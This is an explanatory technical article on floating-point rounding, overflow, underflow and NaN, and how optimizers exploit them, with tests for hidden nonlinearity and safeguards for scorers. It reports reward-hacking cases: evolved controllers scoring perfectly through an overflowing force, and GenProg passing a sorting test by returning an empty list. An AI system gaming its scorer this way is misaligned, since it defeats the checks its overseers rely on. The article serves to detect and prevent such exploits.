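# Floating-point errors that optimizers exploit, and how to check models and proofs against them

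## How computer arithmetic departs from real arithmetic

Computers usually approximate real arithmetic with floating-point arithmetic. A floating-point number has a sign, a fixed number of significant bits and an exponent, much like a number in scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. A format can represent only finitely many of the infinitely many real numbers, so the computer has to round most results to a nearby number that the format can represent. The difference between the exact result and the rounded one is the rounding error. A result can also be undefined, or too large or too close to zero for the format.

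Programmers mostly treat these effects as noise, which is usually right for a program that runs on ordinary inputs but riskier when an optimizer searches for the inputs. An optimizer is any procedure that looks for high-scoring candidates, whether by simulated evolution, reinforcement learning or a language model that proposes them. A scorer is the program that grades each candidate. If the scorer's arithmetic gives an odd candidate a better score than exact arithmetic would, the optimizer may find that candidate and keep it.

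### Formats and spacing

The IEEE 754 standard, adopted in 1985, defines the formats that most processors use. Single precision takes 32 bits: one for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the significant digits. The leading bit of an ordinary binary number is always 1 and is not stored, so single precision has 24 significant bits. Double precision takes 64 bits and has 53 significant bits. *Floating-point arithmetic*, a survey by Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues (2023), gives the ranges below for these formats and for two 16-bit formats common in machine learning. "Normal" numbers are those with the full count of significant bits.

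| Format | Significant bits | Largest finite number | Smallest normal number | Smallest positive number | Spacing just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half precision | 11 | 6.55 × 10^4 | 6.10 × 10^-5 | 5.96 × 10^-8 | 2^-10 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 3.39 × 10^38 | 1.18 × 10^-38 | 9.18 × 10^-41 | 2^-7 |
| Single precision | 24 | 3.40 × 10^38 | 1.18 × 10^-38 | 1.40 × 10^-45 | 2^-23 |
| Double precision | 53 | 1.80 × 10^308 | 2.23 × 10^-308 | 4.94 × 10^-324 | 2^-52 |

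The spacing between consecutive floating-point numbers doubles at each power of two, because every interval between neighbouring powers of two holds the same count of numbers. Numbers from 2^k up to 2^(k+1) are 2^(k-23) apart in single precision and 2^(k-52) apart in double precision. Just above 1, single-precision numbers are about 0.00000012 apart. Near one million they are 0.0625 apart, so a simulated object a million metres from the origin moves in jumps of about six centimetres. From 2^24 = 16,777,216 upward the spacing is 2 or more, so single precision cannot represent odd integers.

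### The standard error model

IEEE 754 requires addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square root to return the floating-point number nearest to the exact result. (In a tie, the default rule picks the neighbour whose last bit is 0.) The nearest number is never more than half a spacing away. For a single-precision result between 2^k and 2^(k+1), half a spacing is 2^(k-24), and the result itself is at least 2^k, so the relative error is at most 2^-24. Near zero this argument breaks down, because the spacing stops shrinking at 2^-149. There the error has a fixed ceiling of half that, 2^-150. Together the two cases give the standard model:

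fl(a op b) = (a op b)(1 + e) + d

Here fl stands for the computed result and op for one of the four basic operations. *Probabilistic Floating-Point Round-Off Analysis via Concentration Inequalities* (Tao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses this form of the model, with |e| ≤ 2^-24 and |d| ≤ 2^-150 for single precision, and |e| ≤ 2^-53 and |d| ≤ 2^-1075 for double precision. The relative error from rounding is e, and d is the absolute error when a result underflows, meaning it is too close to zero for the normal range. At most one of the two is nonzero in any operation. Boldo and colleagues explain that d is always zero for addition and subtraction, because a sum that lands below the normal range is exact.

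Many analyses leave out overflow, underflow, or both. *Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting* (2026) assumes that neither occurs. *Adaptive Precision Cholesky with Error Guarantees* (2026) keeps the underflow term for rounding to low precision but ignores overflow. *A Theory of Complexity, Condition and Roundoff* (2014) gives the usual justification, which is that overflow and underflow are rare while rounding is everywhere, so theorists almost always put no limits on the exponent. This assumption is reasonable when nobody has selected the inputs but poor when an optimizer has, because the optimizer may find the rare cases.

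The model does not hold for undefined operations or for overflow, where the computed result is infinite and no small e can describe the error. It also does not hold on hardware that replaces underflowing results with zero. There, the absolute error can approach 2^-126, about 17 million times the bound on d, and addition is no longer exempt from underflow error.

*Fundamentals of Computing* (2024) points out that the model holds for addition and subtraction only if the hardware keeps a guard digit, an extra digit used during subtraction. Some older machines lacked one. Goldberg (1991), in *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic*, shows that a three-digit decimal machine without a guard digit computes 10.1 − 9.93 as 0.2 instead of 0.17. IEEE hardware does not have this fault, but a similar concern now applies to the specialised cores that run machine-learning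 workloads. According to Boldo and colleagues, the arithmetic of these cores often lacks clear documentation, and researchers have to infer it from carefully designed numerical tests.

Library functions such as sine and logarithm may have larger errors, because the standard only recommends correct rounding for them. The model describes the operations that the machine executes, which may differ from those in the source code. The C and Fortran standards let a compiler fuse a multiplication with the addition or subtraction that follows it and round only once. The expression x × x − x × x can then be nonzero, because only one of the products is rounded before the subtraction.

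### Rounding, cancellation and absorption

The small calculations from here on are constructed for illustration, and they use single precision where they name no other format.

Rounding can occur before a program does any arithmetic. The decimal number 0.1 has an infinite repeating expansion in binary, so a program that uses 0.1 as a single-precision constant actually stores 13,421,773 / 134,217,728, or about 0.1000000015.

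An error of that size matters little until a subtraction removes the digits in front of it. This loss of correct digits, called cancellation, happens when a program subtracts two nearly equal rounded numbers. Goldberg gives an example in three-digit decimal arithmetic, using the expression b² − 4ac from the quadratic formula. For b = 3.34, a = 1.22 and c = 2.28, the exact value is 0.0292. But b² rounds to 11.2 and 4ac rounds to 11.1, so the program gets 0.1, more than three times the exact value. The subtraction itself is exact, so all of the error comes from rounding b² and 4ac. In binary floating point, such a subtraction is always exact when neither number is more than twice the other.

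The same thing happens when Goldberg computes the area of a very flat triangle, with sides 9.0, 4.53 and 4.53, from the textbook formula √(s(s − a)(s − b)(s − c)), where s is half the perimeter. In three-digit arithmetic, s comes out as 9.05 instead of 9.03. The factor s − a is then 0.05 instead of 0.03, and the area is 3.04 instead of 2.34. An algebraically identical formula with the terms in another order avoids this loss of accuracy. The error depends on the formula as much as on the number format, so changing the formula is sometimes a better repair than adding bits.

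Absorption occurs when adding a small number to a large one leaves the large one unchanged. Single-precision numbers above 16,777,216 are at least 2 apart, so 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, and a counter that adds 1 at a time never gets past it. Absorption also affects much smaller totals. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit in exact arithmetic, but in single precision it stops changing after about two million terms. By then the total is between 8 and 16, where the spacing is 2^-20, and each new term is less than half that spacing.

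The order of additions therefore matters, because floating-point addition, unlike addition of real numbers, is not associative. In single precision, with a = 16,777,216, b = 1 and c = −16,777,216, (a + b) + c is 0 but (a + c) + b is 1. This often affects parallel programs, which split a long sum into blocks in a way that can depend on how many processor cores are free.

### Overflow, underflow and NaN

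A single-precision result of 2^128 or more overflows, and under the default rounding rule it becomes infinity. Squaring 2 × 10^19 overflows in single precision, and squaring 300 overflows in half precision, where the largest finite number is about 65,500. Often an intermediate step overflows even though the final answer would be in range. Boldo and colleagues give the example of computing the length of a hypotenuse, √(x² + y²), in double precision with x = 1.5 × 2^511 and y = 2^512. The answer, 5 × 2^510, is well within range, but y² overflows and the program returns infinity.

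An infinity looks wrong when printed, but later operations can turn it into an ordinary number. For example, x/(x² + 1) is close to 1/x for large x. Once x² overflows, the program divides x by infinity and returns 0. IEEE 754 provides status flags that record overflow, underflow and invalid operations, but a program has to read them.

At the small end of the range, the square of 10^-30 is 10^-60, which is below the smallest positive single-precision number and becomes 0. The subnormal numbers lie between zero and the smallest normal number, 2^-126. They are spaced 2^-149 apart, so smaller ones have fewer significant bits. The square of 10^-20 falls in this range and is stored as 71,362 × 2^-149, with 17 significant bits instead of 24.

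Subnormal numbers complicate the circuits, and some processors handle them slowly, so some hardware offers a flush-to-zero mode that replaces every subnormal result with 0. In single precision, this leaves a gap between 0 and the smallest positive normal number, 2^-126, that is 2^23 (about eight million) times the spacing just above 2^-126. Flush-to-zero also allows x − y to be zero when x and y differ, which cannot happen with subnormal numbers. Goldberg warns that a program that checks x ≠ y before computing 1/(x − y) can then still divide by zero.

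OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) gives an example in which the sum of three normal floating-point numbers depends on the order of addition. Let m = 2^-126, a = 2.5m, b = −1.6m and c = m. With subnormal numbers switched off, a + b is 0.9m, which flushes to 0, and adding c gives m. In the other order, b + c is −0.6m, which also flushes to 0, and adding a gives 2.5m. With subnormal numbers switched on, both orders return the exact answer, 1.9m. At the time, TensorFlow built its own operations with subnormal numbers off, while Nvidia's matrix-multiplication library, cuBLAS, left them on, so one program could contain both behaviours.

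Undefined operations return NaN, "not a number". Under the standard, these are 0/0, ∞/∞, 0 × ∞, ∞ − ∞, the square root of a negative number, and the remainder when dividing by zero or dividing infinity by anything. Overflow produces infinities, so it often leads to NaN. In single precision, for example, the square of 10^20 overflows, so subtracting it from itself gives ∞ − ∞, which is NaN instead of 0. Nearly all later arithmetic on a NaN also returns NaN, and ordering comparisons with it are false. A few functions can return a number despite a NaN input. For example, one of the standard's two families of minimum and maximum operations returns the other argument when one is NaN.

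### Fixed-point numbers and integers

A fixed-point number is an integer multiplied by a constant scale. With 32 bits and a scale of 1/65,536, it covers the range from −32,768 to just under 32,768 in equal steps of about 0.000015. Sums within that range are exact in any order, so absorption does not occur. But products still need rounding, the range is narrow, and small values have poor relative accuracy. For example, 0.0001 is about 6.55 steps and has to be rounded to 7.

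Plain integers have no rounding error in addition, subtraction or multiplication, but they can overflow, and on most processors the result then wraps around. In the common 32-bit signed format, 2,147,483,647 + 1 becomes −2,147,483,648, and in an unsigned 32-bit format, 4,294,967,295 + 1 becomes 0. Some systems instead saturate, holding the result at the largest value, and others raise an error. Wrapping is arguably worse for a scorer than the floating-point convention of overflowing to infinity, because infinity still compares correctly with every finite number, whereas wrapping can turn a very large penalty into zero.

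### Why optimization makes rare errors common

Evolutionary search, which imitates breeding, keeps a population of candidates, grades each one with a scorer called a fitness function, copies the best with small random changes, and discards the rest. Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does next. Training runs the policy, adds up the reward, and adjusts the policy to make high-reward actions more likely. In both methods the score guides the search, and a point gained through an arithmetic error counts as much as one gained through good performance.

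Suppose that one random candidate in a million triggers an error that gives it a top score. A tester who tries 10,000 random candidates has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing the error. An evolutionary search with a population of 10,000 tries a million candidates in 100 generations, and if they are still essentially random, the chance that at least one triggers the error is about 63 per cent. One occurrence is enough for selection to spread the error. If the search keeps the best 1 per cent and refills the population with copies, the candidate has 100 copies in the next generation, and those fill all 100 places among the survivors. One generation later the whole population descends from it and triggers the error, except where a mutation has spoiled it. The numbers are invented, but the mechanism requires only that the error raises the score and that copies inherit it. Copies do inherit it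 when arithmetic is repeatable, as it usually is on one machine.

If a small error raises the score slightly, a search can increase the error step by step and may not need a lucky hit to exploit it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' first-hand accounts of such episodes. In one, Karl Sims evolved swimming creatures in a simulator that advanced their motion in simple time steps. The steps were accurate enough for typical movement, but errors built up when body parts moved fast. Creatures evolved that twitched small parts quickly and swam fast on the energy these errors added. The errors came from the time-stepping method and would have occurred even in exact arithmetic, but selection acts on rounding errors in the same way.

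Another of their accounts does concern number formats. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved controllers to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They produced forces so large that the calculation overflowed and sometimes gave zero, which the scorer treated as a gentle landing. The account's title describes this as a floating-point overflow, but rolling over to zero is how wrapping integers behave. IEEE floating point would have returned infinity. This case is anecdotal, as is Sims's. Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions for their interest, so the collection proves that such things happen but doesn't show how often.

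Probabilistic error bounds can also fail when an optimizer selects the inputs. Tao and colleagues compute such bounds, which the rounding error stays under with, say, 99 per cent probability when the inputs follow a known distribution. These bounds are useful because worst-case bounds can be far too pessimistic, since they allow for inputs that almost never occur. One of their examples is x₁x₂ + x₃ with each variable uniform between −1 and 1. To first order, the error is at most (|x₁x₂| + |x₁x₂ + x₃|) × 2^-24, which is largest in corners of the cube, where random inputs seldom fall. But a search that maximizes x₁x₂ + x₃ moves towards one of these corners. The arithmetic is exact at the corner itself, but need not be close to it. Because the optimizer's inputs don't follow the assumed distribution, the 99 per cent probability no longer applies to them, and only the worst-case bound still holds.

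Not every rounding error is dangerous. Suppose that each computed score is within B of the true one. The candidate with the highest computed score then has a true score within 2B of the best available, because rounding can raise its score by at most B and lower the best candidate's score by at most B. If B is a few units in the seventh digit and the candidates' true scores differ in the second, rounding doesn't change the ranking. Even a large relative error may be harmless if it affects only a candidate that is far from the best. Goldberg's flat triangle gets 30 per cent too much area, but an equilateral triangle with the same perimeter has an area of about 15.7, so a search for the largest area would never choose the flat one. Errors are more dangerous when no small B exists, chiefly because of cancellation, overflow or long accumulation. Near-ties are also a concern, because a tiny error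 can decide which candidate wins.

Selection does not favor an error that lowers the score, and it only weakly favors one that changes from run to run, because copies of a candidate do not inherit its lucky result. The search must also be able to reach the error. If the program limits its inputs to a range in which no intermediate result overflows, optimization cannot find an overflow. If the error sits at an isolated point with no slope leading to it, and each candidate has a one in 10^30 chance of hitting it, a search of a billion candidates will almost certainly miss it, just as random testing would.

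Backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, computes gradients from the formulas of real arithmetic, so it can miss slopes that floating-point arithmetic creates. OpenAI noted that backpropagation libraries do not account for the effect of flush-to-zero near 2^-126. Evolution strategies estimate a gradient by running slightly altered copies of the network and comparing their scores, which reflect the arithmetic the machine performs, including underflow.

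## Recognizing networks that compute with rounding and underflow

In 2017, OpenAI used evolution strategies to train a neural network with only linear layers, and the trained network computed a nonlinear function. Jakob Foerster, who ran the experiment, had scaled the network so that underflow would occur, and the optimizer found weights that used it. The effect was measured, but in a network built to show it.

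### Why linear layers should collapse into one

A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of constants called biases. Two such layers in a row compute

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂),

which is a single linear layer with weights W₂W₁. The same holds for any number of layers. Designers therefore put a nonlinear activation function between layers. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0.

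Without an activation function, a network cannot compute even exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Any linear layer f satisfies f(0,0) + f(1,1) = f(0,1) + f(1,0), but for exclusive-or the left side is 0 and the right side is 2.

The collapse depends on the distributive law, which floating-point arithmetic does not always obey. In an example from OpenAI, m is again 2^-126, a = 0.4m, b = 0.5m and c = 1/m. In flush-to-zero mode, a + b is 0.9m, which becomes 0, so (a + b) × c is 0. But a × c is 0.4 and b × c is 0.5, so a × c + b × c is 0.9.

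In this example, a and b are themselves subnormal, so hardware that also treats subnormal inputs as zero would return 0 both ways. The effect also occurs with normal inputs. The sum of 2.5m and −1.6m from the earlier example flushes to 0, but their products with c are 2.5 and −1.6, which add up to 0.9.

The post gives the gap between 0 and m as 2^20 times the spacing just above m, but the correct ratio is 2^23.

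### Foerster's network

The network classified images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, which the network passes through two layers of 512 units to 10 outputs, one per digit. The network has 669,706 weights and biases, but in exact arithmetic it is equivalent to a single layer with 7,850.

The code divides the first layer's output and the later biases by 2^125, then multiplies the final output by 2^125. In exact arithmetic these factors cancel. In single precision with flush-to-zero, the division works as an activation function. It sets a first-layer value z to 0 when z is between −1/2 and 1/2, because z/2^125 is then smaller in magnitude than 2^-126, and passes other values on at the smaller scale. TensorFlow's bias additions in the later layers also flush small values to 0.

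A dead zone like this is the only nonlinearity a network needs to compute exclusive-or. In a small constructed example, D(z) is 0 when z is between −1/2 and 1/2, and z otherwise. The network has two hidden units, D(x + y) and D(0.4x + 0.4y), and outputs the first minus 2.5 times the second. If both inputs are 0, the output is 0. If exactly one input is 1, the units are 1 and 0, because 0.4 falls in the dead zone, and the output is 1. If both are 1, the units are 2 and 0.8, and the output is 2 − 2 = 0.

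Backpropagation doesn't account for the dead zone because it uses the slope of the formula z/2^125, which is the same everywhere. It therefore computes the weight updates of a linear network. The slope of the machine's computed output is 0 between −1/2 and 1/2, and the output jumps at the edges. Evolution strategies do account for the dead zone, because they estimate the gradient from the scores of altered copies of the network, and a copy's score changes if its new weights move a unit into or out of the dead zone for some images.

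The linear network reached 94 per cent accuracy on the training images and 92 per cent on the test images when trained with backpropagation. It reached over 99 per cent on the training images and 96.7 per cent on the test images when trained with evolution strategies and with activations (the values passed between layers) small enough to underflow.

OpenAI reported no run of evolution strategies outside the underflow range, so its comparison with backpropagation changes both the optimizer and the arithmetic. A better test score alone would not show which change was responsible, because one optimizer may simply find weights that generalize better. The difference in training accuracy is harder to attribute to the optimizer. If the network were linear, it could do no better on the training images than the best single layer of 7,850 numbers, whatever the optimizer. Backpropagation should come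 fairly close to that limit, because the usual classification loss for a single linear layer is convex and has no poor local minima. Of MNIST's 60,000 training images, the network trained by backpropagation misclassified about 3,600, and the one trained by evolution strategies misclassified fewer than 600. If the second network were linear, some linear classifier would make less than a sixth of the errors that backpropagation made, and backpropagation would have failed to come close to it.

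That is strong evidence but not proof, because the lowest loss does not always give the highest accuracy, and evolution strategies can optimize accuracy directly. Running evolution strategies on the same network without the factor 2^125 would settle the question.

### Nonlinearity from ordinary rounding

Rounding, like underflow, can make a network nonlinear. *GradIEEEnt half decent* (2023), by Tom Murphy VII under the pen name Tom 7, builds activation functions from rounding in half precision. The paper appeared in the Association for Computational Heresy's *A Record of the Proceedings of SIGBOVIK 2023*. SIGBOVIK is a conference for joke research, but Murphy ran real experiments and published the code.

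His simplest function, plus64, adds 64 to x and then subtracts it. Half-precision numbers are 1/16 apart just above 64 and 1/32 apart just below, so the sum loses the finer digits of x. The result is a staircase with steps of 1/16 for positive x and 1/32 for negative x.

His main function, grad1, multiplies x five hundred times by 1 − 1/2048, the largest half-precision number below 1. It then multiplies the result by 1.3232421875 so that an input of 1 gives an output of 1 in half precision. In exact arithmetic, the function would multiply x by about 1.0365.

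With rounding, the graph is a zigzag line, whose shape can be worked out by hand. Between 1/2 and 1, half-precision numbers are 1/2048 apart. Multiplying x by 1 − 1/2048 should subtract x/2048, which is between half a spacing and a full one, so rounding makes it a full one. Each multiplication therefore subtracts 1/2048, and five hundred of them take 1 down to 1 − 500/2048 = 0.755859375, the value Murphy reports. Below 1/2, the spacing and the step both halve. Inputs from about 0.744 to 1 never cross 1/2, so they all fall by the same amount and the slope before the final rescaling is 1. Inputs from 1/2 to 0.744 do cross, and the lower ones take more of the smaller steps, so they fall less and the slope is 1/2. The pattern repeats at every power of two.

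Murphy could train with backpropagation because he supplied the derivative of grad1 himself. Half precision has only 65,536 bit patterns, so he tabulated grad1 for all of them and computed a smoothed derivative from the table. Training used this table and higher-precision weight updates, but the finished network uses only half-precision additions and multiplications by constants.

He compared several activation functions on MNIST, on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), and on predicting which side the chess program Stockfish favours. "Leaky ReLU" is a conventional nonlinear function, and "identity" returns its input unchanged. For the functions that are linear on paper, he also computed the collapsed single-layer network. The figures are the percentages of correct predictions on data held out from training.

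| Activation | MNIST | MNIST, collapsed | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, collapsed | Chess | Chess, collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU | 99.39 | – | 73.11 | – | 78.17 | – |
| grad1 | 97.29 | 39.19 | 53.56 | 30.58 | 78.92 | 58.19 |
| plus64 | 82.66 | 82.01 | 43.60 | 32.76 | 75.41 | 75.78 |
| Identity | 81.96 | 81.98 | 41.07 | 41.04 | 75.98 | 75.98 |

The grad1 network beats an identity network with the same architecture and starting weights by about 15 points on MNIST, 12 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on chess. Foerster's experiment lacked this control. The collapsed grad1 network does worse than the identity network because training had fitted its weights to the zigzag. The coarse staircase of plus64 gives a much smaller gain, and on chess its collapsed version does slightly better.

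Murphy's identity network reached 82 per cent accuracy on MNIST, against 92 per cent for Foerster's linear network trained by backpropagation. Linear baselines evidently depend a lot on the training set-up, so the missing control would be useful in Foerster's case too.

Foerster's mechanism needs flush-to-zero and activations around 10^-38, but a single operation can then remove a value entirely. Murphy's works at ordinary magnitudes on standard IEEE hardware with subnormal numbers enabled. But each half-precision rounding changes a value by at most about 0.05 per cent, so he needs either hundreds of operations or a large constant that absorbs the small digits. A badly chosen scale factor would be easier to overlook than a long chain of multiplications by constants, which would look odd in a normal network.

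Murphy's functions are also easy to break by accident. Compiler options such as --ffast-math let the compiler simplify x + 64 − 64 to x, so he had to rule those options out.

### What floating-point networks can represent

Both experiments found particular nonlinear functions. Recent theory addresses the broader question of which functions are possible. Classical theorems on this question assume exact arithmetic, under which a network with identity activations can only be linear.

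*Expressive Power of ReLU and Step Networks under Floating-Point Operations* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) studies networks whose activation functions are already nonlinear: ReLU and a step from 0 to 1. It proves that these networks can fit any n input-output pairs with a number of parameters proportional to n, though ReLU networks in formats with a bounded exponent need a mild condition on the inputs. The networks can also approximate any continuous function on the unit cube, up to the unavoidable error of rounding the answer. The proofs assume rounding to nearest and a fixed left-to-right order of addition, and they cover half, single and double precision and bfloat16. Rounding is an obstacle in these proofs, and the networks are designed to work around it.

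*Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows that a network can exactly match any function on inputs between −1 and 1, once the function's values are rounded to the floating-point format. This holds even with the identity activation. The central step of the proof uses rounding errors to send every input up to some threshold to one value and every input above it to another. The proof then uses these threshold units to build indicators for boxes of inputs, then for arbitrary sets, and finally the target function. Murphy had earlier searched for a threshold at zero by hand and by computer, and his solution takes hundreds of lines of additions and multiplications.

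Hwang and colleagues used the same proof to show that a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications with constants, without branches or loops, can reproduce any floating-point program that always halts, takes finite inputs and never returns NaN. They assume rounding to nearest, left-to-right addition and, for the common activation functions, correct rounding.

*Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) relaxes two of these assumptions. Its theorems hold for any fixed order of addition, and for functions such as the sigmoid and tanh, they hold even when the computed values are off by several floating-point spacings. Four layers with identity activations can then represent every function on single-precision inputs smaller than 2^126 in absolute value.

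Not every activation function works. Park and colleagues proved that the first layer must be able to give different outputs for any two different inputs, and that correctly rounded cosine fails this condition. An example is the pair of single-precision inputs 0 and 2^-149 in a domain that extends to 2^26. Near 0, the cosine rounds to 1 for both. To separate them elsewhere on the curve, the layer would need a weight so large that its product with the largest inputs overflows. The identity function does work, although exact arithmetic would suggest that it fails and cosine works.

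These theorems prove that suitable weights exist but give little indication of what training will find. The general construction is close to a lookup table, which would be enormous for an image, because an image has hundreds of inputs and a single-precision input between −1 and 1 has about 2.1 billion possible values. A network built for one order of addition may compute something else under another order, so the theorems don't cover hardware that changes the order from run to run. They also don't cover Foerster's network, because all three papers include subnormal numbers and none models flush-to-zero. The theorems do rule out a general argument that a network must be linear because its formula is.

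### Tests for hidden nonlinearity

Murphy's collapsed networks provide one test. For a network that is linear on paper, a tester multiplies the weight matrices together in double precision and compares the single layer with the original, output by output and in overall accuracy. This should expose computation by either rounding or underflow on the inputs tried. In Murphy's results, collapsing changed the identity network's accuracy by at most 0.03 percentage points and the grad1 network's by 21 to 58 points. A network with ReLU layers does not collapse as a whole, but it should equal one linear layer around any input where no unit is about to switch on or off, so the tester can make the same comparison there.

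The other tests help to identify the mechanism. OpenAI published no results for them, so the outcomes below are what the arithmetic predicts.

Rerunning a network with subnormal numbers enabled tests whether it relies on flush-to-zero. In Foerster's network, values near 2^-125 would then be 2^-149 apart, or 2^-24 after the final rescaling. The dead zone would almost disappear, and accuracy should drop towards that of a linear classifier. Subnormals have to be enabled in every library that the network calls, since TensorFlow and cuBLAS had different defaults. This test would not affect grad1, which works in the normal range.

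Rescaling the activations detects underflow without changing the hardware settings. Multiplying by a power of two changes only the exponent, so in a network of linear and ReLU layers, a tester can scale the inputs and all biases by the same power of two and divide the output by it. If nothing overflows or underflows, the result should match the original output bit for bit. In Foerster's network, replacing 2^125 with 2^100 would be enough, because it shrinks the dead zone from 1/2 to 2^-26.

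Scaling by a power of two does not expose grad1's zigzag, however, because the zigzag repeats at every power of two. A factor such as 1.5 does expose it. For an input of 0.5, grad1 returns 0.5, but if the tester multiplies the input by 1.5 and divides the output by 1.5, the result is about 0.446. For a truly linear function, the two results would differ only by ordinary rounding error.

A trained network was relying on underflow if removing the underflow makes it less accurate, whereas an improvement in accuracy means that underflow was only doing damage. *Reducing Underflow in Mixed Precision Training by Gradient Scaling* (Zhao, Vogel and colleagues, 2020) describes such damage in ordinary half-precision training, where gradients often underflow, making the model less accurate. The standard remedy, loss scaling, multiplies the loss by a constant before backpropagation.

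Changing the number format also works if the new format removes the limitation that the network exploits. Single precision is enough for grad1, because the five hundred multiplications then add a relative error of at most about 0.00003 and the zigzag becomes nearly a straight line. Foerster's network already uses single precision, and switching it to bfloat16 doesn't help because bfloat16's normal range also ends at 2^-126. Double precision works for both networks because it has more significant bits and a much wider range. General methods that rerun any program with random rounding or higher precision use the same idea.

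These tests cover only the inputs that the tester tries. Someone who designs the weights can confine the effect to rare inputs, and attacks on formally verified networks exploit this.

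## Protecting rewards, termination checks and constraints from overflow and NaN

### Feldt's aircraft

In a case from the collection by Lehman and colleagues, Robert Feldt evolved programs to control an arresting system for aircraft landing on a carrier. An incoming aircraft hooks onto a cable, and the program sets the brake pressure on two drums attached to the cable. The aircraft has to stop quickly without too much stress on the airframe, hook, cable or pilot. The simulator sometimes recorded an enormous force as zero, and the scorer counted that as zero stress.

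Feldt expected the search to take many generations, so he was suspicious when early programs braked even simulated heavy bombers very efficiently. He found no bugs in the evolutionary algorithm, so he then suspected the physics simulator. Its calculation of the force when the hook attaches to the cable was overflowing.

Feldt (1998), in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, shows how implausible instant success was. He evolved 80 programs for the same task, each the best from a run of 200 generations with 1,000 programs. The scorer added up penalties, so 0 was a perfect score. On 10,000 test landings, the best program failed 392 times and the average program about 1,300 times. Feldt does not mention an overflow when describing the simulator, but he warns that the evaluation environment is "a single point of failure".

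Lehman and colleagues refer to floating point in the title of their account, but rolling over to zero is typical of integers, so several mechanisms are possible. If the simulator held forces in 32-bit integers, 65,536 × 65,536 would wrap round to exactly 0. Most other overflowing products would wrap to some other number, and about half of those would be negative and pass any upper-limit check. If the simulator used floating-point numbers, the force would have become infinite, but dividing by it later would have given 0. The zero could also have come from a format conversion, because Java turns NaN into 0 when converting it to an integer. Feldt's 1998 simulator was a Java version of an older C program, and Lehman and colleagues do not say which version had the bug.

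The false zero probably affected the stress calculation but not the aircraft's motion. Under the 1998 rules, an aircraft with no braking force would have run past the 335-metre limit and received a large penalty. If the earlier rules were similar, the huge force must have stopped the aircraft while the stress calculation used zero.

A scorer can catch that contradiction. For example, a 10,000-kilogram aircraft that arrives at 60 metres per second has 18 million joules of kinetic energy. Stopping it within 335 metres requires an average braking force of about 54 kilonewtons, ignoring drag. If a run records a successful stop with a peak force below that average, the arithmetic is wrong.

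### NaN in a control loop

NaN can pass a limit check even if it is never converted to zero, because ordering comparisons with NaN are false. The rules "stop if speed > limit" and "stop unless speed <= limit" agree for every number, but when speed is NaN, only the second one stops.

A scorer that starts at 0 and adds a penalty whenever a force exceeds its limit therefore gives NaN forces a perfect score. Lehman and colleagues report a similar mistake that didn't involve NaN, in a test that also counted the absence of violations as success. Researchers were using GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty software, on a sorting program. The test checked whether the output was in order, and GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order.

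In a controller, a single NaN can also outlast the fault that caused it. Suppose a steering controller runs 100 times a second. Each time, it computes the error between the desired and measured positions, adds 0.01 times the error to a running total, and bases its command on both the error and the total. If one measurement is NaN, the error and the total become NaN too. The next measurement may be fine, but the total stays NaN because NaN plus any number is NaN. The command therefore stays NaN until someone resets the total.

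Most controllers clip the command to a permitted range, and clipping can turn NaN into a legal command. Suppose a programmer defines max(a, b) as "a if a > b, otherwise b" and min(a, b) as "a if a < b, otherwise b". For x = NaN, min(max(x, low), high) returns the lower limit. Swapping the arguments of max gives min(max(low, x), high), which returns the upper limit. Swapping the arguments of min as well gives min(high, max(low, x)), which returns NaN, although all three versions return the same result when x is an ordinary number.

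Stumpf (2020), in *Here's Why That Autonomous Race Car Crashed Straight Into a Wall*, describes a real NaN in a control loop, based on Reddit comments by one of the team's engineers. A human was driving the car on an initialization lap when its steering signal became NaN and the steering locked fully to the right. When the car later received permission to drive itself, it accelerated normally and hit a concrete wall. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 381* dates the crash to 29 October 2020. The team's checks covered only valid numbers. The NaN appeared on the telemetry monitors among about 1,500 other values, but the operators were watching the indicator flags, which were all green.

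The engineer did not explain how NaN became full right lock. Clipping would do this if the order of its arguments made it return the right steering limit for a NaN input. No optimizer was involved, and the evidence is anecdotal.

### Maximum, sorting and the best score so far

The same problem affects the code that chooses between candidates. Common ways of taking the larger of two values treat NaN in four different ways:

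| Method | a is NaN, b is 1 | a is 1, b is NaN |
|---|---|---|
| C's fmax | 1 | 1 |
| NumPy's maximum, Java's Math.max | NaN | NaN |
| Python's max, C++'s std::max | NaN | 1 |
| "a if a > b, otherwise b" | 1 | NaN |

The first two rows correspond to the IEEE 754 operations "maximumNumber" and "maximum".

Sorting depends on the library too. NumPy, the standard array library for Python, places NaN after all numbers, so a search that sorts its scores and keeps the last ten keeps NaN candidates ahead of any with numeric scores. NumPy's argmax and argmin normally return the positions of the largest and smallest values, but both return the position of the first NaN if there is one, so switching from rewards to penalties doesn't help. Python's own sort may leave a list containing NaN unsorted without warning. For example, it returns the list [3, NaN, 1] unchanged.

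A NaN can corrupt a running best score in two ways. Under the rule "replace the best if score > best", a NaN never replaces a number, but if the first candidate's score is NaN and the program uses it as the initial best, no later score replaces it. Under the rule "replace the best unless score <= best", a NaN always replaces the best, and the next score then replaces the NaN, however bad that score is.

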